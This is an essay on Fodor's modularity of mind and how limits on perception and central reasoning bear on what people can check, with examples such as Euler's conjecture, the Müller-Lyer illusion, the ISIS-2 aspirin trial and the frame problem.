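# Modularity of Mind and the Limits of What Humans Can Verify

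## What checking requires of a mind

Modularity of mind is the thesis that parts of the human mind are specialised mechanisms, each of which handles one kind of input and draws on a restricted store of information. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the thesis its best-known form in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky both held that the mind starts out with a good deal of structure, and both took seriously the idea that this structure limits what people can think and know. If it does, it may also limit what people can check, meaning which claims, proofs and answers from others they can accept or reject on good grounds.

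### Finding, understanding and checking

In the eighteenth century the mathematician Leonhard Euler conjectured that, for any n above two, it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power. For fifth powers, then, it should take at least five. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, needed only two sentences to refute him. A direct search on the CDC 6600, the most powerful computer of its day, had turned up a case with four:

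27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

A reader who knows only school arithmetic can check that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ by multiplying it out. The fifth powers on the left are 14,348,907; 4,182,119,424; 16,105,100,000; and 41,615,795,893. They add up to 61,917,364,224, which is also 144⁵. Each fifth power takes three multiplications (square the number, square the result, then multiply by the original number), so the whole check takes fifteen multiplications and three additions. After an evening with a pencil, the reader knows that Euler's conjecture is false and has about as good a reason to believe it as any mathematician.

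This reader did not find the four numbers, probably never would have, and does not understand why they work. Lander and Parkin give no reason why the conjecture should fail for fifth powers, or why it should fail at these numbers in particular; the computer tried candidates until one fitted. So a person can check an answer (get good grounds for accepting or rejecting it) without being able to find it or understanding why it is true. The person must still understand what the answer says, and someone who does not know what a fifth power is cannot start, but this takes much less understanding than knowing why the answer is true.

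The same short paper also contains the claim that this is the *smallest* instance. The reader can understand that just as easily, but the evening's arithmetic does nothing to support it. A smaller instance would have a total of at most 143⁵, so its four terms would all come from the numbers 1 to 142, and there are about 17.7 million ways of picking four of those with repeats allowed. Checking one a minute, day and night, would take more than 33 years. Better methods discard most of the candidates early, and a modern laptop can do the search quickly, but a reader who uses one is relying on a program.

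Euler understood his answer, but no amount of multiplying could have confirmed it, because there are infinitely many sums to try. A single counterexample was enough to refute it. The work needed to check an answer can therefore depend heavily on whether the answer is right.

### One faculty of judgement or many

The oldest accounts of what does this checking in a person come from faculty psychology, which explains mental life by a number of distinct powers or mechanisms. *Modularity* (Samuels, 2026) traces this approach to antiquity. Aristotle's first list consisted of nutrition, perception and mind; from the medieval period on, a typical list might include memory, will, judgement, intellect and imagination. The approach lost support in the nineteenth century, partly because scientists associated it with phrenology, the practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, and partly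 because critics complained that a "faculty of reason" merely renames the ability to reason. It returned with the computer, which let psychologists say what function a faculty computes, what steps it follows and what representations it uses.

Faculty psychologists disagree about how to divide the mind into faculties. Fodor calls a faculty *horizontal* if it does the same job whatever the topic. If judgement and memory are horizontal, a person uses one mechanism to judge paintings, lawsuits and income tax, and keeps all memories in one store, which Plato compared to an aviary. A *vertical* faculty deals with only one subject matter. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, thought that all faculties were vertical, and denied that people have a general memory or a general faculty of judgement. In his view, a musician's memory for music and judgement of melody are aspects of a musical capacity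 that has its own organ in the brain.

If judgement is horizontal, a reader checking fifth powers and a juror checking an alibi use the same ability, and a general improvement in it would help both. If Gall was right, they use different abilities that have little in common except that we call them both judgement.

Gall argued from people's uneven abilities that if there were a single faculty of memory, someone who remembers tunes well ought to remember geometry equally well. Fodor, who admired Gall, rejects the argument because one faculty can be strong in one use and weak in another, depending on what else the task requires. He gives the example of top chess players, who remember the positions of pieces far better than they remember other things. This might suggest a special memory for chess, but the advantage disappears when the pieces are arranged in ways that make no sense as a game,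 because the players remember what they understand. By the same reasoning, a person who catches every slip in a proof but misses an obvious one in a contract might have two separate faculties of judgement, or might have a single faculty and little knowledge of law.

Fodor favours a mixed arrangement. His modules are a kind of vertical faculty, which he finds mainly in perception and language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) treats informational encapsulation as more or less essential to them, meaning that a module cannot use most of what the person knows while it computes its answer. Fodor assigns decisions about what to believe to central systems, which combine perception with memory and which he suspects are not modular at all. Most checking is work for central systems, since it ends in a decision to believe or disbelieve, but Fodor thought that cognitive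 science had made "approximately no progress" in studying them.

### Innate information and innate mechanisms

Chomsky also speaks of faculties, which he calls mental organs. He compares them to the heart and the visual system, and says that the language faculty grows in a child much as an arm does. Fodor agrees with much of this but thinks the word "organ" obscures a difference. He reads Chomsky as saying that our innate endowment is mainly a body of *information*. On this view, a child is born knowing certain truths about what human languages can be like, and combines them with the speech it hears to work out the grammar of the language around it. A child doesn't have to know anything, even unconsciously, to grow an arm. Fodor's own modules, by contrast with Chomsky's innate information, are *mechanisms* that process information.

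Memory shows how a limit on capacity differs from a gap in what someone knows. The psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956 that people can repeat back only about seven unrelated items after one hearing. The natural explanation is a mechanism with a limited capacity, which Fodor describes, "with all possible crudeness", as a box in the head from which things start to fall out when it is too full. Nobody would take seriously the alternative explanation that everybody tacitly accepts an inborn rule to learn the first seven items on a list and forget the rest. Fodor does not commit himself to Miller's number.

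Knowledge of a subject could also be innate without there being a special mechanism for reasoning about it. If the axioms of arithmetic were innate, people might still reason from them with the same general machinery that they use for the law or for filling in a tax return. They would need some machinery, though, because a person who had all the right axioms but no means of inferring anything from them would never work out that 7 plus 12 equals 19, even though it follows from what they know.

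Samuels describes a rival reading of Chomsky, on which a module is a capacity rather than a store of information or a mechanism. The theorist describes this capacity abstractly, as one might describe addition as taking pairs of numbers to their sums without saying how anyone does it. In a later chapter, *Two notions of modularity* (2017), Chomsky argues against Fodor that language is a central system that serves both speaking and understanding, whereas Fodor had treated it as an input system for parsing what other people say.

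Whoever is right about Chomsky, the distinction is useful for thinking about what limits a checker. A reader might fail to confirm the sum of fifth powers because nobody taught them what a power is, which an explanation would fix, or because they keep losing track of the carried digits, which a sheet of paper would fix. The troubling possibility is that the reader lacks an idea that no explanation could supply.

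### A minimal hypothesis-tester

In the last part of his book, Fodor argues that a mind that arrives at beliefs by testing hypotheses needs a source of hypotheses, a database, and a measure of how well the data support a given hypothesis. He adds that any such mind has limited resources, most obviously time and memory. Fodor presents this list as part of an argument about the limits of knowledge, but it is equally useful for describing what a mind needs to check a claim, because each item can fail separately.

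Eric Temple Bell, who wrote popular histories of mathematics, told a famous story about a talk Frank Nelson Cole gave at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903. In Bell's telling, Cole worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 by hand on the blackboard, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got the same number, and sat down to applause without having said a word. When someone later asked how long it had taken him to find the two factors, he supposedly answered "three years of Sundays". Anyone with patience can confirm the multiplication, but that doesn't show that the story is true. Leo Corry, a historian of mathematics, doubts it in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, noting that historians tend to distrust Bell's anecdotes and that the Society's *Bulletin* recorded Cole's talk. The recorded text contains much more than the two calculations, including ideas about how Cole found the factors.

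Imagine four people who read Bell and believe him. The first considers only two possibilities, that Bell reported the scene accurately and that he made it up. She rejects the second as far-fetched and accepts the first. Her source of hypotheses didn't include what may well be the right answer, that Cole gave an ordinary talk, earned his applause, and became silent only in the retelling. The second reader thinks of this but has never seen the *Bulletin*, so the most relevant piece of evidence is missing from his data base. The third has read the *Bulletin* but gives more weight to a dozen other books that describe the silent lecture. If all twelve authors took the story from Bell, they count as a single witness, and this reader has misweighed the evidence. The fourth makes none of these mistakes and decides to go through the letters and diaries of everyone who was in the room, but she runs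 out of time and goes on believing Bell.

All four readers give the same verdict, so we cannot tell from the verdict what went wrong. One needs a rival explanation, another a document, another a lesson in weighing sources, and another a free year, and what helps one would not help the others. Even a reader who got everything right could not be certain, because a speaker can publish more than he said aloud.

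Checking Lander and Parkin's equation requires far less. The reader needs only the resources to do the arithmetic, not rival hypotheses or outside evidence, because a fixed rule determines whether two numbers are equal. This is a *local check*, a test that a person can settle by inspecting one part of an answer at a time under a stated rule. Deciding whether to believe Bell requires a *global judgement*, which depends on an open-ended body of background knowledge.

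### Three grades of difficulty

"Nobody can check that" may mean at least three things. One is that the answer is simply not yet known. In 1965 nobody knew whether four fifth powers could add up to a fifth power, but nothing about the human mind prevented people from finding out, and a year later anyone could confirm with pencil and paper that they can.

Sometimes the work is *too hard in practice*. A person confirming by hand that the 1966 example is the smallest would know what to do at every step, but would die before finishing or make so many mistakes that the result would be worthless. More time, more helpers or a faster machine can make such work feasible.

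A question is *out of reach in principle* for a given mind if no amount of time, evidence or effort would help. For example, suppose Lander and Parkin had written their computer program to try only sums of three fifth powers. It could have run forever on the fastest machine imaginable without considering the equation that refutes Euler's conjecture, because it could not generate that equation as a hypothesis. Fodor uses the name *epistemic boundedness* for the thesis that humans are in a similar position, because constraints built into the mind limit the problems they can solve and hence what they can know.

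The grade depends on who is checking and with what tools. A calculation that is too hard in practice for a person working in their head may be routine for the same person with paper. The grades are also hard to tell apart while the failure lasts. For nearly two centuries nobody produced a counterexample to Euler's conjecture. That could have been because the conjecture was true, because the counterexamples lay too far out for a search by hand, or because there was something about them that people could not think of. It turned out that counterexamples existed but the search for them was too long to do by hand.

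### From thinking to checking

Fodor and Chomsky wrote about what minds can think and know. Applying their arguments to what people can check is a further inference, and it may not hold, because a checker does not have to come up with the answer. A person with a defective source of hypotheses might never find an answer but still be able to check it, just as a reader who could never have thought of trying 27, 84, 110 and 133 can still check those numbers.

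But the limit can return in two ways. The checker still has to understand the answer, and a mind that could not form the necessary concepts would gain nothing from seeing it written down. And when the verdict depends on how an answer compares with its rivals, as it does with Bell's story, the checker has to think of those rivals, which is the work that being given an answer was supposed to avoid.

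## Perception and language modules, whose workings cannot be inspected

A reader who checks Lander and Parkin's equation by hand can defend almost every step. If someone asks why the total ends in a 4, she can point to the last digits of the four numbers she added, 7, 4, 0 and 3, which make 14. If someone asks how she knows that the first of those marks is a 7, she can only answer that it looks like one, because she has no idea how her mind turned a pattern of light into a digit.

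In Fodor's account, the perception and language modules, which he calls *input systems*, turn signals from the sense organs into descriptions of the world that a person can think about. Every check a person makes depends on these modules, because a person has to see or hear even a proof in order to check it.

### What makes a mechanism a module

Fodor's 1983 book lists nine features of modules. A module handles a restricted range of questions, operates whether or not the person wants it to, gives the rest of the mind little access to its intermediate steps, works fast, cannot draw on most of what the person knows, and produces fairly simple outputs. It also has its own fixed circuitry in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops in children on a characteristic timetable. Fodor counts a system as modular if it has most of these features "to some interesting extent".

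An encapsulated module can use only a limited range of information. Fodor describes a parser, the mechanism that works out the structure of a sentence, as drawing on the sound of the utterance, its own stored grammar "and nothing else". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces several other features of modules to this restriction. A mechanism with little information to search can finish quickly. If the person's wishes cannot affect it, it will run whether they like it or not, which is why English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise. Its outputs must also require little computation, so vision might produce "dog" or "chair" but not "proton".

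By "fast" Fodor means about half a second or less. People who repeat a speaker's words as they hear them typically lag about 250 milliseconds behind, or one syllable at the usual rate of four a second. In an experiment that flashed pictures one after another, too quickly for anyone to deliberate, viewers who had to match a picture to a description were right 70% of the time when each picture lasted 125 milliseconds and 96% of the time at 167 milliseconds.

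Encapsulation is easily confused with domain specificity. A mechanism that only recognised faces would be domain specific, but it would not be encapsulated if it could use the news that your sister is in Peru to conclude that the woman across the street is not her. Encapsulation restricts what information gets into a mechanism, whereas limited access restricts what gets out. For example, someone who glances at a clock to learn the time usually cannot say, a few seconds later, what the numerals looked like.

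Fodor's claim about fixed circuitry has held up less well. Most sizeable regions of the cortex take part in many tasks, and the area that researchers once thought was dedicated to faces also responds to cars and birds. These findings do not refute encapsulation, since where a process runs in the brain and what information it can use are separate questions.

### From sound to sentence

When someone says, "He found several bugs in the corner of his room," the listener's ear converts changes in air pressure into nerve signals. The parser uses these signals and its stored knowledge of English to build descriptions of the speech sounds, the words and how the words fit together. These descriptions go to central systems, which the listener uses to work out who "he" is and whether to believe the speaker.

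Accounts of Fodor differ on where the language module's processing ends. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion*, take the output to be the sentence's structure without its meaning, while according to the Stanford entry, the listener becomes aware of the meaning of what the speaker said. On both accounts, the listener cannot inspect the earlier stages.

The psychologist David Swinney found a way to study one of these modules. "Bugs" can mean insects or hidden microphones, and he wanted to know whether the rest of the sentence affects which meanings a listener thinks of on hearing the word. In 1975 he and David Hakes had found evidence that it does. Their listeners pressed a button when they heard a particular sound, and they were slower if the sound came straight after an ambiguous word. The delay disappeared when the sentence included "spiders, roaches,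 and other bugs", suggesting that listeners had thought only of insects. Swinney later suspected that too much time had passed between the word and the measurement.

His 1979 experiment let him control that gap. According to *Swinney* (2013), a blog post about the paper, listeners heard the sentence about spiders and roaches while watching a screen. At a chosen moment letters appeared, and the listeners had to decide as quickly as possible whether the letters spelled an English word. People do this faster when a related meaning is already active in their minds. When the letters appeared immediately after "bugs", listeners were faster for both ANT and SPY than for the unrelated word SEW. When the letters appeared three syllables later, they were faster only for ANT.

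So the spy meaning of "bugs" came up even though the sentence had already made clear that these bugs were insects, and then it faded. People do not normally notice the spy meaning in such a sentence, as one would expect if they have no access to this stage.

Onifer and Swinney (1981), in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*, used the same method with words that have one common meaning (at least 75% of uses) and one rare meaning (under 25%). Hernandez and colleagues (2001), in *Lexical and sentential priming in competition*, summarise this line of work: all the meanings of an ambiguous word seemed to become active at once, whichever one the context favoured. This strongly supported a two-stage model, in which the sentence context has an effect only after the listener has retrieved the word.

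That is good evidence for encapsulation, but a network model built by Kukona and colleagues (2014) also predicts Swinney's results, even though it combines each incoming word with the context set up by the words before it. The brief advantage for SPY may mean that context cannot affect the retrieval of word meanings, or only that context takes a moment to rule out the irrelevant meaning.

### Two lines and a ruler

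Fodor's favourite evidence comes from a drawing that the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published in 1889. It shows two lines of equal length with short fins at the ends. The fins on one line fold back like arrowheads (<——>), and those on the other splay outwards (>——<). The second line looks longer.

The effect is large. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, report an experiment by Suzuki and Arashida in which the line with arrowheads had to be about 1.28 times as long as the line with splayed fins before people judged the two equal. At that ratio, a 10-centimetre line with splayed fins looks as long as a 12.8-centimetre line with arrowheads.

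Suppose a viewer measures both lines and gets 10 centimetres each time. She believes the ruler, but one line still looks longer, and learning a theory of why the illusion happens does not help. Fodor asks about her knowledge that the lines are equal, "Why isn't perception penetrated by THAT piece of background theory?" He answers that her visual system has no access to that knowledge. The way the lines look is the output of an input system, while her belief about their lengths comes from central systems, which can also take the measurements into account.

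The viewer still has to use her eyes to read the ruler, but she now looks at which mark meets the end of each line rather than judging how long a line with fins is. She can describe these steps, and somebody else can repeat them. If she doubts the result, she can ask whether she held the ruler straight or whether the manufacturer printed the marks in the right places, and a second ruler will help with both.

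She can't do anything like that with her impression of the lines. She sees only the result, with no earlier step she can check to find where the extra 28% came in. Vision scientists don't have a complete account either, after more than a century of work. Amir and Firestone review a long list of proposed explanations, including that the visual system averages over the whole figure, misplaces the ends of the lines, loses fine detail, or plans eye movements that overshoot. Several of these mechanisms may work together.

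The viewer can at least learn a rule. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Amir and Firestone quote, advises people to mistrust their impressions of length whenever a line has fins on it. Someone who follows this advice will stop being fooled, although the lines will still look just as unequal. But the rule works only for someone who recognises the pattern, and someone who has never seen the illusion has no reason to measure the lines.

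### Do beliefs and wishes change what people see?

Even if knowing one fact does not dispel an illusion, other beliefs may still affect vision. Psychologists have reported such effects since the 1940s. In studies cited in the Stanford entry, people reported that desirable objects looked closer, that faces they classed as belonging to different races differed in skin tone even when the images were equally bright, and that grey pictures of familiar objects looked slightly coloured. Some researchers considered the matter settled. *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”* (Firestone, 2019) quotes Vetter and Newen, who wrote in 2014 that the idea of encapsulated visual processes "cannot be justified anymore".

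*Cognitive penetration* is a direct effect of a belief, wish or other non-perceptual state on perceptual processing, where the effect makes sense given the content of that state. If someone who dislikes a film shuts their eyes, their wish changes what they see, but this isn't cognitive penetration because the wish affects perception only indirectly, by changing how much light enters their eyes.

Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, challenged the whole body of evidence that cognition affects perception. They identified recurring flaws in the experiments and argued that each flaw affects dozens of reported effects. In one well-known experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. Effort may have made the target look farther away, or the target may have looked the same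 to everyone and those with the heavy ball may have concluded that it was far off because it was hard to hit. Woods, Philbeck and Danoff found no effect of effort when they told participants to judge only by how things looked. Another experiment had found that golfers' performance was related to how large the hole looked to them. Firestone and Scholl attributed this to attention, since things tend to look larger and closer when people attend to them.

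The heavy-ball case, like the ruler, depends on the distinction between perception and judgment. An experimenter who collects only estimates of distance cannot tell whether a change is in how far away something looks or in how far away a person judges it to be. *Cognition does not affect perception* ends with a checklist for future experiments that would rule out explanations such as a change in judgment alone.

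The journal printed 34 commentaries on the article, but they did not settle the dispute. Some commentators defended particular effects of thought on perception. Others argued that perception cannot be totally encapsulated, because attention influences it and the senses influence one another.

The senses affect one another. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a mouth say "ga" while a recording plays "ba" hear "da". This is consistent with encapsulation if the speech module takes in lip movements as well as sound. Another illusion, in which people see one flash, hear two beeps and report two flashes, is harder to explain this way, because no plausible specialised system deals with both flashes and beeps. Still, the illusion shows only that hearing affects vision, not that belief does. Knowing that there was only one flash does not obviously help people see just one.

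Results from language are harder to reconcile with modularity. If a cough replaces the first sound of a word, people who hear "*eel is on the axle" fill the gap to make "wheel", and those who hear "*eel is on the orange" fill it to make "peel". The rest of the sentence seems to affect what they hear. Amir and Firestone describe a similar test that Firestone tried with reading. From far enough away, people see "w##t" as a real word, even though two of its letters are meaningless symbols. He put it into the sentence "She w##t to the doctor for a w##t on her foot", which needs "went" and then "wart" to make sense. Readers sheepishly reported seeing "She west to the doctor for a west on her foot".

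The 2025 revision of the Stanford entry calls cognitive penetrability arguably the most serious challenge to modular perception, but judges the case for it "weaker than its proponents make it out to be". It also says that the wheel and peel results suggest that speech perception is sensitive to context. Both judgments seem fair. The best-known reports of wishes and beliefs changing what people see have other good explanations, but it would be rash to conclude that no perceptual process is affected by anything else a person knows.

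### Does everyone see the illusion?

Over six years in the mid-twentieth century, Segall, Campbell and Herskovits tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 cultures (McCauley and Henrich count 17) to find out whether they saw the Müller-Lyer illusion. Each participant saw 12 versions of the drawing, in which the difference between the two lines varied, and said which line was longer. The researchers counted the answers that matched the illusion. Americans in Evanston, Illinois, showed a large effect, while 46 San hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari showed almost none. To explain the difference, the team proposed that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to read the fins as the corners of rooms and boxes.

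McCauley and Henrich used these findings against Fodor, arguing that the illusion cannot show that vision has an inborn, sealed-off structure if some people grow up without seeing it. They distinguish *synchronic* penetration, in which new knowledge or experience changes what a person sees within seconds, from *diachronic* penetration, in which the change takes weeks or longer. They acknowledge that the findings give no evidence of synchronic penetration, and none that adult vision can change even slowly. The variation they describe arises in childhood. On their reading, an adult who sees the illusion cannot get rid of it by learning about it.

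The Stanford entry accepts the variation and argues that a modular view can accommodate it. Children everywhere may be born with the same capacity for language, yet they learn different languages depending on what they hear. Similarly, a child's surroundings might set some features of a visual module as it develops.

Amir and Firestone think there may be little cultural variation to accommodate. The "WEIRD" in their title stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, the kind of society that supplies most participants in psychology experiments. The San result became the standard warning against relying on such participants, but the original study had serious problems. Its fieldworkers depended on interpreters and could not always be sure what participants had understood. The team also excluded many participants, more than half in some samples, some of them because they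 had given the illusory answer every time. With everyone included, the Zulu sample moved closer to the Western ones. Two of the three groups with the weakest illusion were mine workers near Johannesburg and Bété farmers living in rectangular houses, and neither group fits the explanation about corners. In 1905, W. H. R. Rivers reported a stronger illusion among the forest-dwelling Urali and Sholaga of India than among the English.

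Amir and Firestone also cite evidence that does not depend on comparing cultures. Researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the fish saw two equal lines with angled fins at the ends, they went to the one that looks longer to people. The illusion also appears when semicircles or groups of dots replace the fins, and when blindfolded people feel raised lines with a finger, so it is hard to explain by experience with the corners of rooms.

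The most striking evidence comes from nine children in north India, aged 8 to 16, who had been blind from birth with dense cataracts. Surgeons operated on one eye and patched it for 48 hours, and researchers tested the children soon after the patch came off. All nine showed the illusion on every version of the drawing. Even counting only one answer per child, the chance of all nine showing it by coin-toss guessing would be 1 in 512.

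Joseph Henrich and colleagues have objected that the sample was tiny, that the measure was crude, and that the children might have had some sight earlier in life. Amir and Firestone accept that some of the children may have been able to tell light from dark or detect movement close to their eyes, but nobody learns about the corners of rooms that way. Their reply seems strong enough to show that the illusion does not depend on growing up among buildings. The illusion may still be stronger in some places than in others, since having people judge only which line is longer cannot measure its strength. Amir and Firestone leave open the possibility that better studies will find such differences.

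The bias may even be useful. Howe and Purves scanned outdoor scenes with a laser and looked for places where the image on the eye would match parts of the Müller-Lyer drawing. Patterns like the line with splayed fins tended to come from objects that were longer. This tendency was no stronger in scenes with buildings than in scenes without them. Amir and Firestone do not claim that it causes the illusion, but if it did, the viewer's impression would be a good guess about the world that is wrong for the drawing.

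When people check lengths by eye, an error that nearly everyone shares is worse than one that varies from person to person, because ten viewers who each compare the lines will probably agree and all be wrong. The same can happen when reviewers share any other blind spot.

People differ in how they see some other pictures. According to *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of American and British participants shown a pattern called the Coffer illusion saw only rectangles or saw them first. Among Himba people from traditional villages in Namibia, 96% saw only circles or saw them first. Both shapes are in the pattern, so neither group is making a mistake, and a Himba viewer could point out the circles to a Londoner who had missed them. A second viewer helps much more when people overlook different things than when they all make the same error.

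### Observation and theory

Knowledge cannot correct how the lines look, and Fodor described an advantage of this in a 1984 paper, "Observation Reconsidered". He was arguing against psychologists and philosophers who held that people's theories shape what they observe. If they were right, two scientists with rival theories might see different things in the same experiment, and no observation could decide neutrally between the theories.

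Fodor replies that encapsulation prevents this. If the visual system cannot use a ruler's measurement, it cannot use a researcher's hopes either. Fodor uses "observation" for the output of the input systems and distinguishes it from perceptual belief, which a person reaches by weighing that output against everything else they know. Two physicists may disagree completely about what an experiment means and still both see the pointer at 6, because "the way one sees the world is largely independent of one's theoretical attachments".

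Paul Churchland, one of the philosophers Fodor was arguing against, replied in 1988 that training can change perception. One of his examples was musical education, which he thought changes how music sounds. Fodor objected that Churchland would have to show that learning music theory makes the difference, and not just listening to a lot of music.

McCauley and Henrich object that if years of experience can change how things look or sound, people with different histories may observe different things even if no theory is responsible, and they would then lack common ground. They are right that Fodor needs that common ground. His case is good when the two physicists trained in the same laboratory and differ only in what they believe, but weaker when they have spent years looking at different things. However, McCauley and Henrich's main evidence is the study of the San and the Americans, which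 no longer gives their objection much support after Amir and Firestone's criticisms.

Theory-neutral observations can still be false. Physicists of every school would say that the line with splayed fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion looks longer. Their agreement gives them a shared starting point, but they would still need a ruler to find out that the lines are equal.

Encapsulation also does not protect an observation after a person has made it. One of the testers for Segall's team admitted that after 10 or 20 participants he had come to expect certain answers. When somebody gave a different one, he still heard it, but he felt an impulse to ask them to reconsider.

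## Judging a claim against everything one knows

The viewer of the Müller-Lyer lines relies on central systems when she decides to believe her ruler. In the last part of his 1983 book, Fodor argues that these systems cannot be encapsulated, because nobody can tell in advance which of a person's beliefs they will need.

Fodor had little direct evidence about central systems, so he argued by analogy with science. Scientists also have to decide what to believe, and they do it in public, where philosophers can study how evidence supports a hypothesis. If people settle everyday beliefs in a similar way, what is true of scientific confirmation should also be true of central systems. Fodor thought scientific confirmation was both isotropic and Quineian.

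### Evidence from anywhere

Reasoning is *isotropic* if any known fact may turn out to be relevant to any claim. Fodor writes that, in principle, "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only we could think of ways to connect them. In 2012 the physicist Fusa Miyake and her colleagues found such a connection. They measured radioactive carbon in the rings of old Japanese cedars and found a sharp rise between the years 774 and 775. Trees take in carbon from the air, and radiation from space produces the radioactive kind, so a burst of radiation must have reached the Earth at about that time, most likely from the Sun. In 1900, astronomers would not have counted tree rings as evidence about the Sun.

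Reasoning is *Quineian* if the support for a claim depends on properties of the whole belief system, such as its simplicity. The name comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that beliefs are tested against experience together rather than one at a time. For example, in the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had calculated. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, which became known as Vulcan. This was sensible while Newton's theory worked so well elsewhere. But Vulcan does not exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with his new theory of gravity. The Vulcan hypothesis then lost most of its support, although Mercury's recorded positions had not changed.

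If central systems work at all like science, they cannot be encapsulated, because any fact they could not access might be the relevant one.

### A line of a proof and a drug trial

Logicians have a detailed theory of deduction, but philosophers of science have nothing comparable for confirmation. Fodor thinks this is because deductive validity is a local property and degree of confirmation is a global one. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so its validity depends only on the premises and the conclusion. How strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis also depends on what else people have reason to believe.

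Suppose line 4 of a proof reads "if n² is even, then n is even", line 7 reads "n² is even", and line 8 concludes "n is even". To check the step to line 8, a reader only has to see that line 7 matches the "if" part of line 4 and line 8 matches the "then" part. This rule, *modus ponens*, works for any sentences, so she doesn't have to know what n stands for or who wrote the proof. Line 4 might be false, but she can check that separately. Nothing she learns later can make the step invalid, because a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added.

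The reader does need to have the rule. Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, points out that a system containing "A" and "if A then B" will produce "B" only if it also has modus ponens or a similar rule. He uses this to question whether computation is local, since what a symbol does depends on the system around it. This is a minor problem for proofs, because people can write down the rules and agree on them beforehand.

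A local property can still be hard to detect. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every argument in standard logic, whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A written proof avoids this problem by breaking the argument into steps small enough to check.

Checking whether a drug trial supports a causal claim is different. ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988, randomly assigned 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks to take aspirin or a placebo. Within five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 people in the aspirin group (9.4%) had died of heart attacks or other vascular disease, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 in the placebo group (11.8%). A reader can confirm these percentages with a calculator and use a standard formula to find that, if aspirin did nothing, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million trials.

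Those local checks don't settle whether aspirin saved anyone. The reader also has to believe that the allocation really was random, and that the researchers didn't leave out some patients without saying so. She should take into account that aspirin makes blood less likely to clot, since clots cause most heart attacks. She also needs to know what other trials found, and whether any with disappointing results went unpublished. She can't get any of this from the death counts, and nobody could give her a complete list of what else to consider.

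The researchers also divided the patients by star sign. Among those born under Gemini or Libra, 150 died in the aspirin group and 147 in the placebo group, so aspirin seemed not to help them, though it seemed to help everyone else a great deal. The researchers reported this as a warning that such subgroups can mislead. Hardly any doctor would conclude that Libras should avoid aspirin, but doctors might well have taken the same numbers seriously if they had come from patients over 70.

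If you divide patients into any twelve groups, some groups will probably look bad by chance. Readers are so confident that this happened here because they also believe that a person's star sign has no effect on how a drug works. This belief draws on astronomy, which has no obvious place in a discussion of heart attacks, so the reasoning is isotropic. It is also Quineian, because accepting the result would mean rewriting a great deal of well-supported science to explain a small number of deaths.

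### One person and a scientific community

The argument so far has been about science, and a person deciding what to believe may not reason the way science does. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), thinks Fodor has confused the two. One brain makes an ordinary inference in a few seconds, whereas scientific conclusions come from thousands of people who work over centuries, use mathematics and instruments, and correct one another's mistakes. Histories of science also leave out many of the false starts, such as cold fusion.

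Pinker describes how a discovery about radioactive decay could change our definition of art. The definition may depend on whether all human cultures have art, which may depend on how old art is, which may depend on the radiocarbon dates of cave paintings. Pinker doubts that a typical person, working alone and without a hint, would make even connections much simpler than this one. Carruthers similarly argues in *On Fodor's Problem* that we have no reason to expect one unaided person to match science, which has books, records and diagrams, and changes over months or centuries.

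Fodor anticipated this objection in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), replying that it was "wildly implausible" that human cognition had changed radically a few hundred years ago. Pinker quotes this reply and rightly calls it a non sequitur. Pinker's objection was that one mind differs from the whole of science, which would be true even if minds had never changed.

Wilson finds another gap in the argument. Fodor notes that rationality includes preferring simple theories and not changing one's beliefs without reason. But a standard of good reasoning does not show how people in fact reason, and people with limited resources may only come near it. *Too little and too latent*, a commentary published with a summary of Fodor's book in 1985, puts the doubt more personally, remarking that Fodor believes in "the integrity of his own belief system" to a degree the commentary's author cannot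 manage for his own.

I think part of Fodor's case survives.

A juror who keeps bees may doubt a witness who claims that a bee stung him during a downpour, because she knows that bees rarely fly in heavy rain. She makes this connection alone and in seconds, and no lawyer would have listed beekeeping as relevant to the case. So people can sometimes judge a claim using knowledge from a seemingly unrelated subject. This doesn't show that they usually find the relevant fact, or that they weigh a claim against their beliefs as a whole. A jury without a beekeeper, or with a distracted one, may believe the witness.

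### Which beliefs to reconsider

A person who learns something new must also work out which of their other beliefs it affects. Fodor connects this with the *frame problem*, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted a robot to use logic to reason about its own actions. If it paints a box, it should conclude that the box has changed colour, but also that the box is still in the same place and the door is still shut. It would be hopeless to write a separate rule for everything that each action leaves unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved this technical version.

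Philosophers took up a broader version of the problem. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them "roughly faithful to the world" when it acts. He illustrated the difficulty with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon. The robot knows this, but it pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They build a third that can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of consequences it has found to be irrelevant, when the bomb goes off.

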